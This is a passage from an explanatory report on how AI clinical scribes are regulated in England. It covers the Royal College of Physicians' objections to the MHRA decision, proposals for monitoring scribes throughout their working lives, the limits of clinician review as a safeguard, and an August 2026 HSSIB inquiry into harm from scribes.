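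The Royal College of Physicians argues for stricter rules in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. The college objects that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them, and that responsibility for safety falls on individual clinicians and NHS trusts. Makers of scribes not classed as medical devices also avoid the legal duties to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. Those duties would help reveal rare omissions that pilots are too small to find.

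Stricter approval before sale would not be enough, because models and patients change. A national commission on AI in healthcare recommended monitoring products throughout their working lives instead of relying on a single approval (*Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*). For low-risk scribes, mandatory incident reporting and notice of model changes might achieve more than certification, at a lower cost.

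The argument for lighter rules depends heavily on the clinician's review. That review is a more credible safeguard when a doctor signs a note about a consultation that ended five minutes ago than when a nurse reads a summary of a patient's day in a home that no clinician visited. The case for strict rules is therefore stronger for monitoring summaries than for scribe notes, even if their omission rates are the same.

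Better evidence about harm from scribes may come from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England. According to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the body opened an inquiry in August 2026 into how scribes may contribute to harm and who is accountable for their safety. The inquiry covers adult hospital care and should report in summer 2027.
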